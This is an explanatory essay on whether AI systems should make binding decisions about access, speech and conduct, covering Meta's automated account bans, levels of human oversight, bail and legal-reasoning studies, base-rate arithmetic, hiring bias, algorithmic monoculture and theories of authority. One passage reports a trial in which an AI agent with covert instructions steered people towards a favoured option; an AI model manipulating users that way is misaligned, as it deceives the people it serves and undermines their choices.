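# Whether AI systems should be allowed to make binding decisions about what people may access, say or do

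## What a binding decision is, and when a machine has made it

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide questions about people that an official or employee would otherwise decide, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, whether a post stays up, or whether a visitor is old enough to enter a site. Some of this software only advises, but some acts on its own, closing an account or refusing a request before any person has looked at the case. Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can read a post or an appeal and reply in words, have widened the range of decisions that institutions can hand over to software. The dispute over whether institutions should hand over binding decisions is partly about accuracy and partly about authority, freedom and responsibility, and all of it depends on what "binding" means.

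In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, marked Camille Hanson's accounts for deletion. Hanson and her husband live in Portugal and run an English-teaching business through those accounts, which had nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Meta accused her of breaking its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed. A week later Meta refused the appeal and added: "You cannot request another review of this decision." It never told her which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. When the newspaper asked about her case and four others, Meta investigated, admitted a mistake and gave the accounts back, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the same report.

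Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a policy page from the same month, reserves certain tasks for people on its expert teams, including "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement". In a companion announcement, Meta (2026) wrote that people would "continue to play a key role" in such appeals. This is a looser promise, because an engineer who designs and audits the appeals software plays a key role without deciding any appeals.

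Several reports cast doubt on the stronger promise. Constantin describes Hanson's failed appeal as automated. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, cites the Financial Times as reporting that by June about half of all review requests went to language models instead of people, and that Meta wanted to automate at least 90% of them for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. "Review requests" may include much more than appeals against closed accounts, so the figure alone does not refute the policy. Users' testimony is more direct but less reliable. More than 750 people sent usable comments on the case that became *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to examine its moderation. Many of them believed that no human had looked at their case even on appeal, and some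 had received a refusal within moments of appealing. The Board calls these experiences anecdotal. Still, a person is unlikely to have read the file before a refusal that came within moments, whereas Hanson's week-long wait is consistent with either human or automated review.

Meta replied that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper raised, and that its newer ones make fewer mistakes than its staff. If so, Hanson's ban is not evidence against the newer tools. But Meta also conceded by this reply that software made the bans, and it did not say there who or what refused the appeals.

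### What makes a decision binding

A binding decision changes what a person may or can do unless someone with the power to overturn it does so. The decision subject is the person whose access, speech or action is at stake (here Hanson). The deploying institution is the state body or company that uses the system and in whose name it decides (here Meta). The institution delegates when it lets an AI system make decisions that people would otherwise make on its behalf.

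A decision can be binding even if it is wrong or temporary. Wallace reports that on 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action, and then blamed its automated protections. The suspension was brief and mistaken, but it still bound the organisers, who could not use the account while it lasted.

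The clause about power to overturn also matters when an outside body reviews a decision. In the European Union, a user who has lost an appeal can take the case to a certified out-of-court dispute body, but Notebookcheck points out that the platform need not follow the result. The platform's ban is therefore still binding, because the outside body can only recommend lifting it.

A recommendation is an output that a human decider is free to reject and has the time and knowledge to do so. A clerk who is allowed to reject an output but has only ten seconds and no case file is not receiving a recommendation in this sense.

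Rankings and warnings are harder to classify. A ranking orders posts or job candidates and leaves everyone free to do what they could before, though a low enough position may seriously harm them. A warning tells someone what will follow if they go on. Meta's strike system, as the Oversight Board describes it, shows how either can become a binding decision. A first strike usually brings only a warning. After further strikes, an Instagram account loses live broadcasting or its place in recommendations, and at a set threshold Meta disables the account. Dropping an account from recommendations as a penalty is a binding decision, because the account loses something it had qualified for. The first warning takes nothing away immediately, but the strike that comes with it counts for a year towards a ban.

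Decisions bind in two ways. Some change what a person is entitled to do. When an agency revokes a driving licence, for example, the former holder can still drive but breaks the law by doing so. Others make the act impossible, as when a gate stays shut or a password stops working. Meta does both to a banned user. It disables the account, so the user cannot operate it, and forbids the user to open another. Some of the Board's commenters opened new accounts anyway and lost them for breaking that prohibition. The difference matters morally because only a rule leaves people able to disobey, including when they judge that disobedience is right.

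### Four degrees of delegation

Institutions can involve software in a binding decision to very different extents:

1. With machine advice, a person decides after seeing the system's output. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who consults an AI system's assessment of a customer before deciding on a loan.
2. With a human veto, the machine's decision takes effect unless a person objects. A benefits office might stop payments every Friday to everyone on a list that the software has drawn up, except those whom a caseworker has struck off it.
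3. With human appeal, the machine's decision takes effect at once and a person hears complaints afterwards. Meta's policy page describes this arrangement for disabled accounts.
4. In a closed loop, the machine decides and also hears the appeal. This is what many of Meta's users believe happened to them.

Moving from machine advice to a human veto changes what happens when a caseworker does nothing. Under advice there is no decision, but under a veto the machine's decision stands, so haste, fatigue and a full inbox all make it more likely to take effect. Human appeal shifts the burden to the person subject to the decision, who has to notice it, understand it and complain. An institution can lighten that burden by starting the review itself, though Hanson had no assurance of this. Under pressure from Brazil's electoral court in October 2026, Meta listed among its measures a human review within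 two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts, according to Wallace.

An automated appeal against an automated decision can be genuine, since a second system could weigh evidence that the first one lacked. The Oversight Board objects more narrowly to appeals in which a company runs the same inputs through the same automated process and expects a different result. It asks companies to let users submit written reasons and, in borderline cases, to prioritize human review, meaning review by a person who has the power to change the decision.

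### Formal and real authority

An organisation chart does not show which of the four degrees is in force. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is control over the outcome in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. Real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative, so a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers keep the right to sign off on the decision.

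An institution can give a machine the power to make binding decisions without intending to. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of how workers in three fields deal with AI systems, classifies the systems by what the workplace expects. It calls a system an assistant if evaluating and overriding its output is part of normal professional practice, and a manager if the institution expects staff to follow the output and justify any departure from it. In one arrangement, the system made the decision and the workers only had to explain it to customers. Software doesn't hold an office as a judge or a supervisor does, so its outputs get their force from an organisation's rules. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes this point when it distinguishes a system's authority from its competence and from people's willingness to rely on it. A system's accuracy therefore doesn't determine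 how much authority it has.

A person's signature on a machine's output does not always make it a human decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a standard for research teams that can also be used elsewhere. Under it, approval is substantive only when the person giving it can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Staffing affects all of these. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the Guardian some moderation teams had shrunk to two-thirds or even half of their former size. Meta denies that its moderation is failing. But if the employees are right about the numbers, some people with formal power to reverse a ban have little time to use it.

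Even a person with time to review a machine's output may defer to it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such output despite having grounds to doubt it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws on earlier experiments to argue that machine outputs change how people weigh evidence and how confident they feel, even when the decision formally remains theirs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which people whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. The size of the agents' effect depends on how many people would have chosen the same option unaided.

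High agreement between reviewer and machine reveals little about whether the reviewer is checking the machine's work, because a conscientious reviewer of an excellent system would nearly always agree with it, and so would someone who never opened the file. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests distinguishing the two by adding deliberately flawed proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewers override. If reviewers approve most of the flawed proposals, the machine is making the decisions, even if humans sign them.

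### Four test cases

Whether a credit score is a binding decision depends on how the lender uses it. The score is a recommendation if a loan officer can look into the reasons for a low score and lend anyway, but it determines the outcome if the bank rejects everyone below a cut-off. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a score can itself count as the decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

Whether a spam filter's decision is binding depends on the person affected. The filter works without human involvement, but it hardly binds a recipient who can open the spam folder and read the message. It does bind the sender, who cannot reach the inbox and rarely learns why. A filter that deletes messages before they reach any folder binds both sender and recipient. A decision can therefore be fully automated without being binding, or the reverse.

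An age check that keeps a visitor out is a clear example of a binding decision, because the visitor cannot enter until a person or a machine reverses the result. Offering to accept an identity document instead makes the decision easier to reverse, but it is still binding. OECD's *Meta's AI-Driven Account Purge Causes Mass Suspensions and Follower Losses* (2026), an AI-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes a sweep of Facebook and Instagram for under-age, fake and inactive accounts that also suspended legitimate users, especially in Taiwan. Those suspensions were binding even for users who could easily prove their age.

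A chatbot's refusal is the least clear of the four cases. It doesn't take away anything the user is entitled to, and the user can often rephrase the request or ask elsewhere. But within the service, the user cannot get the answer, and nobody in the conversation can overrule the refusal. The refusal is more binding when the user has fewer alternatives, such as when the chatbot is the only way to reach an office or a company.

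The deploying institution may be unable to lift the refusal either. Park describes three levels of control over a commercial model. The vendor fixes the model's values in training, the organisation that buys access writes instructions for it, and users ask it questions. In tests on 20 business decisions with two options each, Park compared an open model before and after the training that instils such values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave good reason to. The tests covered advice to managers, not refusals to the public. If the result also holds for refusals, a company that uses a vendor's chatbot to deal with the public may enforce limits that it did not choose.

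### Two kinds of mistake

A wrongful refusal blocks or punishes someone who should have been left alone under the rule applied. Statisticians call it a false positive, and Hanson suffered one. A wrongful permission, or false negative, lets through what the rule forbids. In a grave example from the Oversight Board's case, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta acted on them only after she complained to employees she knew. Wrongful permissions also harm people, so a system that never closed an account by mistake could still be a bad one.

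Counting the mistakes takes a decision about whose conduct is on trial. Of the five bans that the New York Times raised, Meta judged two to be errors and one to be justified, 凤凰网科技 reports. Hackers had taken over the other two accounts, and Meta maintained that it had been right to ban them, because the hackers had broken its child-safety rules. One belonged to Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Judged by what the accounts did, Meta made two wrongful refusals. Judged by what their owners did, it made four. (Five cases picked by a newspaper give no error rate on either count.)

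The number of mistakes also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the thing being looked for is present, such as the share of accounts that commit fraud. When the base rate is very low, even accurate software can flag more innocent people than guilty ones.

### States and companies

States delegate decisions about benefits, taxes, visas and policing to machines, and companies do the same with accounts, credit, posts and purchases. A person refused by a state usually has no other state to turn to, and the state can back its refusal with force. For that reason, constitutions and human rights law bind states directly. A company's power rests mostly on a contract that the user accepted, and the company can tell a user who complains to try a competitor.

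The strength of that answer depends on what users can take with them when they leave. After his ban, the man who threatened the journalist kept posting on other platforms, but to a much smaller audience. Rodney had to persuade sponsors that her group had existed for 17 years, because they saw an account with 500 followers and thought it was an impostor. For people like her, leaving means losing most of what made the account valuable. The Oversight Board holds Meta to international standards on free expression partly because of this power over users, although its recommendations do not bind the company.

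Sometimes the state and the company act together. A legislature may require platforms to check users' ages, while each company chooses the software and sets its threshold. An adult who fails the check on one site may face the same requirement on the next.

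## The case from accuracy, consistency and scale

If an institution refuses to hand a decision to a machine, it still has to make the decision. Somebody at Meta must judge whether an account is defrauding people, and that person may be tired, rushed or stricter than the colleague at the next desk. The main argument for delegation builds on this:

1. Someone must make these decisions.
2. Institutions owe people the procedure that makes the fewest mistakes and treats like cases alike.
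3. In some fields, machines now do this better than people.
4. So in those fields, machines should decide.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese applies a version of this argument to government decisions. He responds to calls for a right to a human decision by arguing that people should instead have a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He draws on the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues for a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and he thinks people may one day claim machine decisions as a right. He also considers delay, since some agencies keep applicants waiting for years. He makes exceptions for one-off circumstances and fundamental choices of value, and he wants governments to test and audit each system repeatedly, so his conclusion depends on evidence about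 particular systems.

Companies also argue from scale. Meta enforces its rules on billions of pieces of content, far more than it could pay people to read. The company said in June that AI already did half of its content review (Axios, cited in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

### Bail decisions

The best-known evidence that machines decide better comes from bail hearings, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions of what defendants would do if released. Bail suits this comparison because the judge's task is largely to make the same prediction, whereas a judge passing sentence also weighs punishment and deterrence. Court records also show whether released defendants came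 back to court.

But they show this only for people whom a judge released. If the judge jails a defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released ones of the same age with the same charge and record, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that no database contains, such as a gang tattoo.

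Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of the problem because the courts had assigned cases more or less at random to judges, some much more lenient than others. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants, but the lenient judges released many whom the strict ones would have jailed. The researchers could use the algorithm to select which of those released defendants to jail, then look up what they had done after release. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try a range of assumptions about what they would have done if released.

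In these simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime (chiefly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could do either while reducing racial disparities.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a pattern in the judges' mistakes. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges. This is good evidence for the value of consistency, since the model had learned their general policy without the variation from case to case.

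Later research gives the argument weaker support. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm only where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing them everywhere would do so depends on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime.

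*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw a score from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a defendant's age and criminal history. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble without it. Judges who had not seen the score disagreed with it in about 30% of cases, and in those cases the score was harsher than the judge about twice as often as it was more lenient. The researchers also tested a large language model, which also did worse than the judge, although a result from 2024 is weak evidence about current models.

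These findings are compatible because the systems were very different. Kleinberg and colleagues built a flexible machine-learning model, whereas the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six such pretrial tools. When comparing a defendant who went on to offend or abscond with one who did not, the tools rated the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. So one algorithm's success in one court is not evidence for a different product used in another.

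### Language models in the judge's chair

Most binding decisions, unlike those of a bail algorithm, apply a rule to facts. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. Earlier researchers had given the same appeal to 31 American federal judges, varying which side precedent supported and whether the defendant seemed remorseful or contemptuous. The judges gave precedent little weight and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done in the same experiment.

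In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, on a case in which a judge must decide which state's law governs damages for a passenger badly hurt in a car crash. Nebraska would allow her the full $750,000, but Kansas, in the test materials, caps the award at $250,000. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the crash happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the one where both parties lived. The designers created eight versions by varying the court, the place of the crash and which party deserved sympathy. The 61 federal judges who took part had chosen the legally correct state 52% of the time. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs.

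Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and most of the other models beat the judges. Two scored only 50%, and one of these, GPT-4.1, shows that a model can be consistent and still be wrong. It always chose the state where the parties lived, which was always correct under South Dakota's standard but never under Wyoming's rule.

Posner and Saran compare the 200 runs to repeated answers from one individual, not to answers from 200 judges, so the runs show that GPT-5 is consistent on this problem, not that it is reliable across the law. In tests from 2025 that they cite, some older models gave different answers to the identical legal question in up to half of cases. The judges' results have limits too, because the judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

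The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. The designers had an answer key, but Posner and Saran doubt that it is right for South Dakota. The standard there lists several considerations and lets a court depart from the law of the parties' home state, so a judge who chose the other state's law may have used discretion that the standard allows. Under the Wyoming rule, which leaves no such discretion, the judges' scores in the four versions average about 77%. GPT-5 still scores higher, but by about half the original margin.

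The judges also tended to depart from the key in one direction, applying the Kansas cap in 31% of cases when the key called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that many of them thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman two-thirds of her damages and could use the vague standard to justify avoiding it. Someone who thinks judges should soften harsh rules may consider those rulings better than GPT-5's. On that view, a perfect score shows only that GPT-5 applies the law as written. Posner does not expect AI to replace human judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

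Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call it a false promise that a language model could settle disputes over a legal text by finding its objective meaning. Outside the courts, too, people who know a rule well can disagree about whether a post is satire or a threat, or whether an advertisement is deceptive or merely boastful. In such cases, an error rate measures how often the system disagrees with whoever decided which answers were correct.

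Defenders of machine decisions can reply that human deciders face the same disputed rules and interpret them differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases in which judges' decisions varied enormously even though courts had assigned the cases at random. An applicant whose outcome depends on which judge hears the case has a real complaint, and a single model would remove it by applying the same interpretation to everyone. This reply is good on consistency, but it does not show that the model's interpretation is right, so the institution still has to choose an interpretation and defend it.

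### Meta's 13% and 10%

Meta's claims concern a system that already makes binding decisions. Constantin reports that in July 2026 a spokesman said the newer tools made 13% fewer mistakes than the company's own staff and found 10% more violations. According to Harrison Dupré, the company repeated both figures to the Guardian in November, saying they were averages from its "latest tests".

Meta ran these tests itself, using its own rules. It says that before deploying a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If the 13% comes from the same kind of test, a "mistake" is a decision that Meta's experts would not have made. This comparison is a sensible way to find out whether software applies company policy better than ordinary staff do, but it cannot detect mistakes that the experts share, and users may object to the policy itself.

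Both figures are also relative. Reducing mistakes from 10% of decisions to 8.7% is a 13% improvement, and so is reducing them from 1% to 0.87%, but ten times as many people are harmed in the first case. "Fewer mistakes" could mean either that Meta flagged a smaller share of all innocent accounts or that a smaller share of its penalties were wrong.

The average probably combines very different results for different kinds of violation. In March, Meta reported that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation its AI had caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If those tests are comparable with the later ones, the improvement in some other areas must be below 13%, and in a few the AI could be worse than people.

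The accuracy of human reviewers can change too. If a company halves its moderation teams, the remaining reviewers have less time for each case, so an AI system can outperform them more easily. Institutions that owe people the procedure with the fewest mistakes should therefore also compare the system with reviewers who have enough time, unless they can show that such reviewers would cost too much.

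### Why a better system can still be wrong about most people it bans

Even if Meta's figures are right and describe wrongful flags, the chance that a banned user broke the rules depends on how common violations are. Suppose a platform checks a million accounts, of which 1,000 break its rule against fraud. Its system catches 950 of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 honest accounts, or 4,995. If the platform bans every flagged account, it bans 5,945, and only 950 of those bans, or 16%, are right.

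Reducing wrongful flags by 13% leaves about 4,346 and raises the share of bans that are right to 18%. (Meta's other improvement cannot apply here, because a system that already catches 950 of 1,000 violators cannot catch 10% more.) For half of the bans to be right, the platform would have to cut wrongful flags by 81%.

The original system is nonetheless right about 99.5% of all accounts. A system that banned nobody would be right about 99.9%, since only one account in a thousand breaks the rule. For the same reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against judging crime predictions by overall accuracy. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

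The problem arises because rule-breaking is rare, so the same software can be acceptable in one use and terrible in another. If 100,000 of the million accounts broke the rule, the system would catch 95,000 and wrongly flag 4,500, and about 95% of its bans would be right. A platform can get closer to that accuracy by running the system only on accounts that other users have reported, provided that honest accounts do not attract many false reports.

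None of this shows that people would do better. If human reviewers had produced the original 4,995 wrongful flags, the machine would still be better, and the third premise of the argument for delegation would hold. But the comparison leaves out other ways a platform could respond to a flag, such as asking for identification, pausing payments or passing the account to a person.

The premise that someone must make these decisions also looks weaker at this scale. No platform would pay people to investigate a million accounts when nobody had complained about most of them. Without cheap software to do the search, many of the 4,346 honest people would have faced no decision. The platform may still be right to search, because 950 active fraudsters can do a lot of harm. But it then has to justify banning between four and five honest people for every fraudster, and it can't do that just by pointing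 out that human reviewers would have banned five.

### Mistakes that fall on particular groups

A low average error rate does little to help a group that suffers most of the errors. Meta says that its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Harrison Dupré reports that employees told the Guardian the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English. Both claims could be true, since a system can accept text in a language and still misinterpret jokes written in it.

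Even without any such weakness, it is hard to say what treating groups alike requires. On the imaginary platform, one group of users might have the high base rate of 10% and another the low rate of 0.1%. If the system catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest users in both groups, its error rates are equal, but about 95% of its bans are right in the first group and only 16% in the second. The platform could bring the shares of correct bans closer together by setting a different threshold for each group, but then its error rates would differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that no system can satisfy both kinds of equality when base rates differ, except in highly unusual circumstances. The duty to treat like cases alike does not settle which kind matters more.

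A study of hiring found a more straightforward bias. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten openly available language models to choose which of two applicants to call for an interview. They changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest different combinations of race, sex and age, and repeated the test across 76 occupations. They compared each model before and after post-training, in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models.

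Post-training also made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience fitted the job. Bone and colleagues could examine intermediate versions of only one family of models. In that family, the stage of training that most improved selection also increased the age bias. An employer that tested only for good matches would have seen the improvement and missed the increase in bias. The models were small enough to run on a single processor, so larger ones may behave differently.

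Defenders of delegation answer that people are biased too. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, describes the criminal justice system as "inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions, and disparate in its impacts". Defenders also argue that machines are easier to check. Posner and Saran could give GPT-5 the same case 25 times in each of eight versions, but a judge would not agree to that and would remember the earlier versions. Researchers can send employers fictitious applications, but these reveal discrimination across many firms and rarely show what one manager would have done with a different name on the application. According to Coglianese, Huq also argues that engineers can in principle correct a machine's bias mathematically, whereas human bias is very hard to remove.

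This reply works against people who reject machines merely because they are biased, but it works less well when outsiders cannot test the system. Bone and colleagues could run their experiment because the developers had published the models, but a user whom Meta has banned cannot rerun her case under another name. The advantage over human deciders therefore remains potential until the institution deploying the system gives someone independent enough access to test it.

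### One model, the same mistake everywhere

Human prejudice varies from one office to another. Bone and colleagues cite a large study in which American employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, with wide differences between firms. An applicant whom one firm unfairly rejected still had a fair chance at some others. That chance shrinks if all the firms use the same model, which is called algorithmic monoculture.

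Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that decisions as a whole can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any single decider's own judgement. A group of independent deciders benefits from its members' different views of the same candidates, and it loses that benefit when they all consult one source. Few institutions can afford to build their own systems, which *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives as a practical reason to expect convergence.

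*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines the resulting harm, outcome homogenization, as the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. Its experiments gave mixed results, and when several systems shared an underlying model, the effect depended heavily on how developers had adapted that model to each task. Bone and colleagues found a clearer pattern, with the share of applicants rejected by all ten models rising from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. In the post-trained models, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups.

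Buying from different vendors may not help much. In one set of tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On a yes-or-no decision such as a ban, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they fail on the same cases, which the 60% figure does not show. The findings are still a reason for caution about using a second model to review appeals against the first model's decisions.

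Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the second of whom also co-wrote the 2021 paper, offer the main reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work however many algorithms the firms use. Rejection by one firm also doesn't imply rejection by all, because that firm's favourite candidate takes the job and leaves the runner-up at the top of the next firm's list. This is a strong objection to reading the 17.3% as a forecast of unemployment, since the same rival could beat an applicant ten times in the experiment but would take only one job in a labour market.

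However, the reply holds only if the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each decider admits everyone above a fixed score, a shared algorithm leaves more people with nothing. Bans, age checks and fraud checks mostly work this way, since one person losing an account doesn't free a place for another.

Sharing fraud-detection software can protect lenders better while leaving many more honest people with nowhere to borrow. Suppose that three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of sound borrowers as suspected fraudsters and miss 5% of real fraudsters. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse about 125 sound borrowers in a million, and at least one will accept about 14% of fraudsters. If the lenders share one model, all three will refuse 50,000 sound borrowers in a million, but they will accept only 5% of fraudsters.

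Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm. A correction would reach all the lenders at once. Until someone corrects the algorithm, though, a creditworthy borrower it misjudges will get the same refusal from every lender.

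## Whether a machine can hold authority over a person

Even if engineers corrected the lenders' shared model until it made fewer mistakes than any loan officer and treated every group of borrowers alike, that alone would not oblige anyone to obey it. A woman who is good with money may know which purchases her neighbour will regret, but she has no right to block his bank card. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that might one day govern.

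Coglianese's case for a right to the better decision seems to avoid this fallacy, because he compares the machine with an official who already has the power to decide. But performing better does not give the machine that power. A retired lawyer who judges cases more accurately than the sitting magistrate can't take over her court by proving it. Someone with the right to appoint him has to do so.

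The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes several things that a right to decide might include. One is the liberty to issue directives and enforce them, whether or not anyone has a duty to comply. Another is the power to create duties, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit. An age check that keeps a visitor out of a page needs only the liberty, because it works whether or not the visitor cooperates. A notice revoking a driving licence is only a threat unless it is backed by practical authority, the standing to give directives that people have a duty to follow because of who gave them. So a machine without practical authority could still be a legitimate means of keeping people out, if whoever installed it had the moral right to do so.

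### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of practical authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. This makes authority depend largely on results, so a machine might seem able to qualify.

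Imagine that a wildfire is approaching a town and a traffic system tells each driver which road to take. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, and Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, set out the parts of Raz's view, which apply to the drivers as follows:

1. Dependence: directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The drivers want to escape and ought not to trap one another, so the system should choose routes for those reasons and not to keep traffic away from a sponsor's hotel.
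2. Normal justification: people must be likely to act better on their own reasons if they treat the directives as binding than if they work things out for themselves. No driver can see every road, so the drivers probably would.
3. Pre-emption: the directive replaces the reasons it reflects and does not just add to them. A driver whom the system sends north should not weigh that instruction against her hunch about the southern road, because the system has already considered the southern road.
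4. Independence: on the question at hand, getting it right must matter more than deciding for oneself. Few people mind who chooses their route out of a fire. Many would mind if an equally reliable system chose their husband or wife.

Some arithmetic supports pre-emption, even though it sounds like blind obedience. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) quotes Raz's example of a financial expert who is right about whether to sell shares in 20% more cases than Raz is. If Raz is right in 70 cases out of 100, the expert is right in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 34 cases and the expert will be right in 27 of them. If Raz knows nothing else about those 34 cases, he does best by deferring to the expert every time.

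Often, though, people do know something else, as when a driver sees that the bridge ahead has collapsed. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that an automatic habit of obeying the state, which people can override for good cause, would probably lead to better outcomes than the stricter deference Raz describes. If that is right, Raz's own concern with results counts against pre-emption.

People's knowledge of their own case matters most when the decision concerns their conduct. Meta claims that its software makes 13% fewer mistakes than its staff, but normal justification depends on whether a person does better by following the software than by following their own judgement. Camille Hanson, whose accounts Meta banned for fraud, knew better than any classifier whether she was defrauding people. A fraudster also knows whether he is defrauding people, but he has moral reasons to stop and would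 act on them better by obeying the ban. On this reading, the software has authority over the fraudsters it catches but not over the honest people it bans by mistake.

Raz's defenders can answer that honest users also need the rules enforced, much as footballers need a referee whose wrong calls still count. This is fair, but it depends on how good the enforcement is. On the imaginary platform where 84% of bans hit honest users, honest users would have good reason to prefer a different procedure.

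Dependence is also harder to satisfy than it looks. According to Kirby, a directive must come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects, whereas a fraud model finds patterns that accompanied fraud in old data. Cyr, in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, lists ways such patterns can fail to match the relevant reasons. Developers may encode the wrong rule or train the system towards the wrong goal. They may also use records that cover public assistance but not private insurance, so the system has more information about poor families than about rich ones. An agency can reduce these problems by choosing goals and data carefully, but then the agency, rather than the model, is weighing the reasons.

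### Objections to the service conception

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks Raz mistakes having good reasons to follow someone for being under their authority. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, describes Darwall's counterexample, in which Darwall has to save for retirement and would do best by simply following a financial expert's directives. This seems to satisfy Raz's normal justification thesis. Yet if Darwall ignored her and bought a boat, he would be foolish, but he would not have disobeyed anyone entitled to his obedience. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, says that Raz's thesis supplies "reasons of the wrong kind". On his view, genuine authority makes people accountable for complying.

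Raz agreed that the expert lacks practical authority but denied that this refutes his account. She has only epistemic authority, which gives people reasons to believe something. Once she has named the best pension fund, her client knows which it is and no longer needs her orders. McBride explains that Raz was thinking of other cases, where an authority coordinates people or draws a definite line where the boundary was vague. Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism.

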